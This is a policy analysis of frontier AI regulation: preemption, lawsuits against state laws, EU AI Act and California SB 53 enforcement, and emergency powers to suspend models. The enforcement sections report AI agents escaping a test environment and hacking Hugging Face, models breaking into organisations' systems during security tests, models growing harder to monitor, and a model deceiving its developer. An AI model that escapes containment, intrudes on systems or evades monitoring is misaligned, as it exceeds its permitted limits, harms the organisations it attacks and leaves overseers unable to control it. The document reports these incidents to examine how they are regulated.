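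Differing state rules also cost money. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He thought inconsistent rules would hurt small businesses most. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

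A strong federal law may also need preemption to pass. According to Cimino, some members of Congress have deep reservations about a bill that doesn't restrain regulation. In return for section 9, the July FRONTIER bill would have required licensed verifiers for the largest developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do neither. Someone who cares only about safety could reasonably give up a few modest state laws to get both.

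That trade makes sense only if the federal law is strong and ready to apply. The patchwork is also smaller than CCIA's count of 131 laws suggests. Most of those laws have nothing to do with frontier models, and the three states that regulate frontier developers use similar terms. Congress could get much of the uniformity by matching the strongest state protections, as Butler proposed to the same panel, and leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts. A state could still pass a stricter law the following year. Companies want to prevent that, while supporters of state laws want to keep the option in case Congress falls behind the technology.

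### Trahan's revision and the new Congress

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the July clause with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the revision also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

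Courts would need a way to decide which law is more protective. A state might require a report within 24 hours, but only after someone has died, while a federal law allows 72 hours but also covers stolen model weights. A judge who compared the laws duty by duty could keep the state's deadline for deaths and the federal duty for thefts, but one who compared them as a whole would have to choose between them. Federal rules on medical privacy, which let "more stringent" state laws stand, define that phrase separately for different kinds of rights. The revised bill could do the same for audits, reports and disclosures.

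From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will control the committees and the agenda, so another moratorium on state rules that imposes no federal duties is unlikely to pass. They still can't enact Trahan's version alone, because most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate and Trump can veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

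If the parties can't agree, state laws stay in force. Supporters of those laws can accept that, so they have little reason to give them up for a weak federal standard. Companies have more reason to compromise than they did in June, partly because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and some of those states may pass frontier AI laws. The more of these laws companies expect, the stricter the national rule they should be willing to accept in exchange for a limit on what states can require.

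### Free-speech claims against disclosure

A lawsuit can stop a state law without a vote in Congress. Most duties in the state frontier laws require a company to publish or report something, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech.

The result depends largely on how closely a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. An intermediate test requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. Under the most lenient test, the state needs only a rational reason to require the information.

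Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, is testing these limits in California. The state's AB 2013 law requires AI companies to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, is too vague, and destroys trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

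The trial court applied the intermediate test and refused to suspend the law. An appeal was pending in July 2026. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers feared a broad free-speech ruling could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten those laws less.

Some duties on frontier AI developers are easier to defend in court than others. In 2024, the same appeals court ruled for Musk's social network X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law forced X to express opinions on contested political subjects. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is easier to attack than a duty to report that someone copied a model's weights, because the assessment requires a judgment on which experts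 disagree and the report only states a fact. Legislators can lower the legal risk by asking for test results and procedures instead, wherever these would serve the same purpose.

### Interstate-commerce claims

Courts also read the Constitution as barring states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. In its Colorado suit, xAI argued that the state was regulating work done entirely elsewhere, since the company has no offices in Colorado.

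The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from farms elsewhere. A state can generally set conditions for products sold within its borders if it treats local and outside firms alike. California's frontier law clearly does, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. A challenger could still argue that the burden far outweighs the local benefit, but it would need evidence of real costs, and publishing a document costs little compared with training a frontier model.

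### How a lawsuit delays a rule before judgment

A constitutional case can take years, so companies often ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the law while the case continues. They normally have to show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that an injunction is fair to both sides and the public. These orders protect companies from irreversible harm under laws that turn out to be invalid, such as having to publish a trade secret.

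A company that waits too long to challenge a state law can weaken its request for an emergency order. Minnesota banned AI tools that create fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026. xAI asked for an emergency order three days before that date and nearly three months after the governor had signed the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge took the delay as a sign that the harm was not immediate. The judge later refused an injunction for much the same reason, without deciding whether xAI was likely to win.

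An injunction may also help only the company that asks for it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot block a policy for people who have not sued. In September 2026, a Montana judge stopped the state from enforcing its deepfake law against a political committee and its treasurer but left it in force for everyone else, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. If one developer won such an order against SB 53, its competitors would still have to comply unless they also sued or a trade group sued on their behalf.

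The main developer suits against state AI laws in 2025 and 2026 all came from xAI.

| State law | Filed | Justice Department's role | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, on training data | December 2025 | None reported | Injunction denied, appeal pending in July 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 24-205, on discrimination by AI systems | April 2026 | Joined with its own complaint | Enforcement against xAI paused by agreement, then the state replaced the law |
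| Minnesota's ban on fake nude images | July 2026 | Filed in support of xAI | Injunction denied, appeal filed in September 2026 |

*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported the Minnesota filing in August. The filing shows that the department will also support a developer against a law that has little to do with catastrophic risk. None of the three suits directly challenges a frontier safety law.

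### Colorado's SB 24-205

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024, although he worried that it would drive technology firms away. The law covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, healthcare and similar matters. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage a protected group. Developers also had to disclose how they checked for and reduced this discrimination, and businesses had to assess their systems' effects every year. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

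Companies originally had until 1 February 2026 to prepare. After a special session in August 2025, legislators moved the start to 30 June 2026. Polis convened a working group, which published a proposed amendment on 17 March 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out its four constitutional claims. Besides the interstate-commerce argument, the company claimed that the law forced it to change what its chatbot Grok tells people, and that terms such as "high-risk" were too vague. It also objected that the law treated people unequally by exempting efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

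The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and relied only on the claim of unequal treatment. Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle* reports that the department called this its first constitutional challenge in an AI case. The unequal treatment argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which contain no rules on discrimination.

xAI and the state then agreed on a pause. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI would ask for an injunction only after the attorney general had finished writing rules under the law, and the state would not enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided that request. This saved both sides from arguing over rules that did not yet exist. xAI also got the main benefit of an injunction without having to persuade a judge that it would probably win, and any delay in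 the rules would have extended the pause. The state made no such promise to other companies, which had to keep preparing for June.

Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled, and SB 24-205 never took effect. The new law, due to start in 2027, relies on notices and disclosure. Frankel (2026), in *AI Reporter*, attributes the repeal to industry pressure and legal challenges. The lawsuits probably led legislators to finish the rewrite sooner, but they can't have started it, since the working group had published its proposal three weeks before xAI went to court.

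The 2025 postponement may have mattered more than the litigation. If the law had taken effect in February 2026 as planned, companies would already have paid for much of their compliance work by the time xAI sued, and repeal would have saved them less. Legislators would also have had some evidence of what the law cost and whether it protected anyone.

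## Investigating and fining a developer

A developer pays a penalty for breaking a safety standard only if an authority learns of the breach, proves it and imposes a penalty that survives any appeal. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. California's attorney general has been able to sue under SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, since January 2026. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a fine or a corrective order under either law.

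### The steps of an EU case

Suppose a developer reports that its new model passed every test for cyberattack skills, but an engineer there knows that the company never ran half of them. She can tell the AI Office anonymously through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A business that builds products on the model can file a complaint. Members of the public can also file complaints, but their form doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. A scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can also alert the Office.

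The Office would probably begin by requesting information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the developer's test records and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the developer intentionally or negligently gives an incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it even if the model turns out to be safe.

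If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for source code, model weights and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off its logs so it can't see which tests the evaluators run. In the invented case, the evaluators could run the missing tests and compare the results with the developer's report.

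The Commission can then request changes under *Article 93*, but the wording makes safety measures harder to obtain than paperwork. The Commission can tell a developer to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, without testing the model, but that clause doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that delays access to its model therefore also delays these requests, although the Commission has separate powers to restrict a model. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action.

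Under *Article 101*, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings before fining it. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can see the documents behind the findings. If the Commission still fines it, the developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and the risk of an increase discourages appeals made only to gain time.

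These rights protect a developer from an official who has misunderstood its model. They also let it slow the case by asking for longer deadlines, questioning an outside expert's independence and claiming that documents contain trade secrets. The Commission has no deadline for opening a case, but it must impose any fine within five years of the end of the breach. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court.

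A determined company can resist the Commission's competition enforcement for more than a decade. The Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's shopping search in November 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017. Google lost its last appeal in September 2024. An AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

### What the Commission has done since August

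The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, 27 days after it gained the power to fine. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission used one set of requests to ask about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

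In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both had disclosed serious incidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient.

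The Commission followed up in the autumn. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

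Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

A case over the summer's incidents would face at least two legal problems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before their release, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is easier to make about a model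 already on sale than about one the company has never released.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the safety duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could also argue that a penalty introduced in August can't cover what it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued into August, such as an uncorrected, inadequate risk assessment, or against a misleading answer to one of the Commission's requests.

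The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate. Soares (2026) reported in July, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law. Soares also quotes Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the pattern for years. Four months in, the Commission had asked questions quickly but had not publicly opened a case.

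### Whether the AI Office has the staff

The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025 and was aiming for 140, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Only two of its six units, compliance and safety, work on enforcing rules for models and agents. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act as a whole. For comparison, METR, a private organisation that mainly tests whether models can act dangerously on their own, has about 30 employees.

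Pay makes it hard to hire more specialists.

| Employer | Yearly base pay for senior technical staff |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000 |

The pay figures for companies, which come partly from salary websites, exclude shares, so the real pay gap is probably wider. The EU can't match what the companies pay, but the British government pays far more than the EU for similar work.

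The Office also needs secure computers, because the right to demand a model's weights is of little use if it can't store or run them safely. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for getting the computing power. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

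Hiring outside experts would help, but few are fully independent. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This guards against lenient evaluations but may exclude some of the most experienced people, since evaluators usually learn about unreleased models by working with the companies that make them.

### What a state attorney general can do

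SB 53 gives California's attorney general weaker powers than the Commission has under the AI Act.

| Step | European Commission | California attorney general under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of a breach | Incident reports, expert alerts, complaints and whistleblowers | Incident reports to the state's emergency office, and whistleblowers |
| Getting information | A binding request, with fines for misleading answers | A subpoena under general state law, which a court can enforce |
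| Examining the model | Access to the model, its code and its weights | No specific power |
| Deciding on a breach | The Commission | A judge or jury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Appeal | The Court of Justice of the EU | California's appeal courts |

A large developer can face the California penalty if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. There appears to be no published figure for the staff or money California devotes to SB 53.

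At the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards.

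Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both come from general law much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws, and that the attack was therefore foreseeable. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. The court had not ruled on these allegations.

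SB 53 would have been a poor basis for such a suit. It counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, with a narrow exception for some models that deceive their own developer. It also provides for a penalty but not for a court order to stop or change dangerous practices, which a judge can issue under the general laws.

The suit gives some support to Dickinson's view that legislatures could rely on general law instead of writing rules for AI. But public nuisance law doesn't specify which tests a developer must run, so the parties may spend years arguing over what reasonable care required. A specific standard would settle part of that argument in advance.

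Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. There was no sign by early December that the court had agreed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry into AI laboratories, again with no public complaint or order by then. The FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about safety, but it usually can't fine the company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

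### When the developer writes its own standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer decides most of the commitments in it. The developer can also change those commitments if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the attorney general can't reject the justification.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to get an outside evaluation of any model that scores above 50% on a test of cyberattack skills. A new model scores 60%. If the company releases it without the evaluation, it has broken its framework and risks a penalty. But it could first raise the limit to 70%, explain that the test had become outdated, and then legally release the model without an outside evaluation, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

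Some of these changes are sensible, because tests become outdated and a company that could never revise its framework would write a very cautious one. But the law still rewards vague promises, because they are harder to enforce.

A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows the problem with vague promises. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its safety framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. There is no public sign that the attorney general took up the allegation. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a statute could apply the same rule to safety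 frameworks.

In the same month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and older than SB 53. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace and leave the world less safe. That may be true, but the change makes the company's safety limit depend on what its rivals do.

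Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covers a July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The report's seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Many of them share the institute's concerns, which may have affected the grades they gave. The finding on commitments is less open to bias because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

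A legislature could reduce the problem and still let companies change their frameworks. It could set minimum contents for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act's summary proposes, or let companies strengthen a promise immediately but require them to wait 90 days before weakening one. In the invented case, the company would then have to delay the release or pay for the evaluation. The EU is less exposed to this problem because the AI Act's duties continue to apply whatever a developer writes in its framework.

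### How much a fine deters

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue, and there is a 10% chance that an authority will detect a breach and impose the maximum fine.

| | Fine of $1 million | Fine of 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| Time the company needs to earn it | About 10 minutes | About 11 days |
| Average cost of a breach at a 10% chance | $100,000 | $150 million |

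If skipping a safety test lets this developer release a model early and earn an extra $20 million, the breach is profitable under the $1 million fine even if the authority is certain to catch it. Under the 3% fine, it is profitable only if the chance of a fine is below about 1.3%.

The EU's fine is likely to be lower than the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must keep the fine proportionate. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the average cost with a 10% chance of being fined would be $15 million, and skipping the test would be profitable again. California's penalty applies to each violation, but the attorney general would need to prove 1,500 violations to reach $1.5 billion.

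Adding investigators also does little to deter breaches when fines are small. Raising the chance of a fine from 10% to 50% adds $400,000 to the average fine for a breach under the $1 million fine, and $600 million under the 3% fine. A legislature that wants more deterrence from SB 53 would therefore have to raise the penalty before paying for more investigators.

Developers may fear other consequences more than the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a one-time penalty. If a fifth of the hypothetical developer's revenue came from the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it $2.5 billion. Victims may also sue over a breach, and customers may leave. But these costs also depend on someone discovering the breach.

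On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with President Trump that promises "robust internal controls". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as voluntary. It has no penalty for violations, but a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord could still face a suit for misleading the public. California's case against OpenAI already includes a claim about deceptive safety statements, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

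## Who must agree before a model can be stopped

A developer that pays a fine can keep selling its model. An authority has to suspend a dangerous model to keep it from people who might misuse it, and a suspension can cost the developer a large part of its income. The European Commission already has powers to restrict general-purpose models, but no American statute expressly lets an official suspend a frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe. At the end of 2026, members of Congress were considering several bills that would grant this power. Two of them, the FRONTIER Act and a draft written by Anthropic, cover nearly the same emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model first and justify the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require a judge to agree beforehand.

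### One dangerous model under two bills

Suppose a large developer has just released a model. Its outside evaluator finds that the model can guide someone with little training through making a contagious virus, providing details that aren't publicly available, and concludes that one attack could kill thousands of people. Under either bill, the evaluator must warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

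Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model as soon as the warning arrived. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's consent. The first order is provisional and requires only a preliminary judgment that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Normally the Secretary must first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip this step by giving written reasons if the danger is too close to wait.

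The table shows the latest date for each step, counted from the day the developer receives the order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Congress has a copy of the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | The developer must have asked for a hearing, if it wants one |
| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
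| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the government has to prove that adequate evidence supports the order and show the developer everything it relied on. But the Secretary makes the final decision, so the official who suspended the model also judges whether the suspension was right. A final order needs a written finding based on facts. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding, and if the Secretary does nothing, the model goes back on sale.

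The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can lift the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, the test judges apply to agency rules. The model normally stays suspended during the case. The order also covers modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

A developer that broke the order could be fined up to $10 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might still profit from breaking the order. Its managers would have a stronger reason to obey, because anyone who wilfully breaks the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

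Anthropic's draft would start with the same warning, but the Commerce Department would then have to ask a judge of the same Washington court to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The developer could keep selling the model until the judge ruled.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, reads the draft as also requiring the government to show the judge in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not defer to the government's judgment, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer. In the invented case, the developer might offer a filter that blocks questions about viruses. The government would then have to persuade the judge that users could get around it.

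| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend the model? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who has to go to court? | The developer, after a final order | The government, before any suspension |
| Can the developer sell the model in the meantime? | No | Yes |
| Can another federal agency suspend it because of the same danger? | No | No |

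### What counts as an emergency

Under both bills, the danger must be imminent and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Both would let the government halt a model that its developer uses only internally, and both would have the developer choose and pay its own evaluator.

Neither bill would allow a suspension over a flaw likely to kill 30 people. The FRONTIER Act also counts only the harm from a single incident. A model might therefore stay on sale after helping 40 criminals poison two people each, or 80 people in total.

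The bills cover different dangers. Anthropic's draft lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control, according to CNA. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and certain crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If the invented model gave instructions for making a nerve gas instead of a virus, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it under the FRONTIER Act, but a judge might not be able to under the draft.

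The word "imminent" may be harder to apply than the numbers. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The government could argue that the risk is present as soon as the public can use the model, even if nobody has planned an attack. The developer could answer that a catastrophe must be close. Under the Act, the Secretary would apply the phrase first and the model would be off the market while a court considered the dispute, whereas the same dispute would delay the suspension under Anthropic's draft.

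The threshold is also high compared with the incidents that made Congress consider these powers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A suspension would require only the risk of such harm, but it would have been hard to show that the attack on Hugging Face threatened harm on that scale. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the company had copied the threshold from California law and that it was "probably time" to reconsider it.

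### The rest of Anthropic's draft

Anthropic based the draft, called the AEGIS Act, on a policy framework it published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts, developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. The framework covered companies that trained very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with high research spending but no sales would therefore qualify, but it would stay in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act.

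Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for proposing a bill at all. Other developers had made less finished proposals. OpenAI, for example, had published a blueprint in June for federal regulation that would have written recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

Bullock preferred some parts of Anthropic's draft to the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, auditors would be employed continuously and have better access to information, although he thought the access clause might violate constitutional limits on searches. But he considered the draft weaker overall because it would give the government almost no power to write detailed rules, would not license evaluators, and would make a suspension harder to obtain. He thought a new bill should require more than the FRONTIER Act because political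 support for AI safety had grown since July.

### Is the draft weaker than existing law?

Calvin went further than Bullock and argued that the draft would leave the public less protected than it is now. State courts can generally order a stop to dangerous conduct, and in principle they could use that power against an AI developer. By October 2026, eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, Mowshowitz reports in thezvi. Calvin said the draft appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Only the federal government could then act, and it would have to meet the draft's demanding test.

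His argument is strongest on the powers of the states. If he reads the draft correctly, it would remove a remedy that several states were already seeking. By early December there was no public sign that any court had granted that remedy, so nobody knows how much protection the existing power offers. The draft would, however, give the Commerce Department an explicit right to ask a court to stop a model. It could therefore make it easier for the federal government to stop a dangerous model, and harder for a state to do so.

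Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said Congress should guard against its abuse, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that nobody could meet it. Anthropic's promise to preserve the states' role in regulating shutdown capability does not fully resolve Calvin's concern, because a state could require an off switch but lack the power to order anyone to use it.

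The draft's test is demanding compared with the federal workplace safety law, which lets officials ask a court to act against a danger that could kill or seriously injure a single worker. The court can issue a short emergency order before hearing from the employer. A judge could rule on a request about an AI model just as quickly, so requiring a judge's approval need not cause a long delay. The government is more likely to lose time collecting the evidence the draft requires.

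Mowshowitz objected to the comparison. He argued that courts can weigh costs against benefits when the danger is ordinary, but some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue about it later. He also pointed out that most of what the government knows about a model may come from an evaluator the developer chose. If that evaluator was too cautious to raise the alarm, the Commerce Department might have no case. Cimino said Anthropic was still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

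### What happened in June 2026

Officials could also use a power to suspend models against a company they dislike. Bullock favours the FRONTIER Act but acknowledged that its emergency and rulemaking powers would be the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. He thought this might justify weakening them. The journalist Kelsey Piper read the draft as a sign that Anthropic feared giving the executive branch such discretion.

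Anthropic had reasons for that fear. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the controls concerned foreign users, but Anthropic cut off everyone to avoid breaking them. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports the company's account that access stopped on 12 June, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could use the models again on 1 July.

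Lau and colleagues report that officials asked OpenAI in the same month to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. This suggests a wider concern about powerful models, so the episode does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic. But they only made a request of OpenAI, while they placed Anthropic under a legal restriction. The department also reserved the right to reconsider the matter even after it withdrew the controls.

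The FRONTIER Act would have made such a suspension more orderly. The Commerce Secretary would have had to write down the preliminary basis for it, state the conditions for lifting it, and send a copy to Congress by 15 June. Anthropic could have applied at once to have the order lifted and received an answer by 26 June. The Secretary could not have issued a second provisional order without materially different facts.

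These safeguards would have done little to shorten an unjustified suspension. The controls lasted 18 days, but the Secretary would have had 30 days from a hearing request to decide. No court could have reviewed a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless Anthropic had a constitutional claim. If the Secretary let the order lapse after 45 days, a court might never examine the evidence. The bill therefore lets a hostile official harm a company for up to 45 days with little risk that a judge will intervene.

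Anthropic's draft would prevent that kind of abuse, because a judge would have to see the evidence before the model was taken off the market. But this protection might not have applied in June. Cimino said the draft does not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act blocks other ways of restricting a model only where an imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. An official who said the aim was to keep a model from foreign users could argue that neither bill prevented this.

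Congress could limit this abuse by letting the Secretary stop a model immediately but requiring the government to defend the order before a judge within a few days. Mowshowitz similarly wanted a formal way to stop a model, with a quick way for the developer to challenge the decision in court. Congress would also have to decide whether the same review should apply to export controls that in practice take a model away from all its users.

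### The executive order that Trump postponed

The government would have less need for emergency orders if it tested models before their release. In May 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity that included a pre-release review of models. The White House cancelled the ceremony on 21 May, about three hours before it was due to start.

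*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the cancellation followed a few last-minute phone calls, and names one caller, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks reportedly told Trump that some people in the industry worried a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and help China overtake them. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. One source said Trump simply hated regulation, so he might have had doubts even without the calls.

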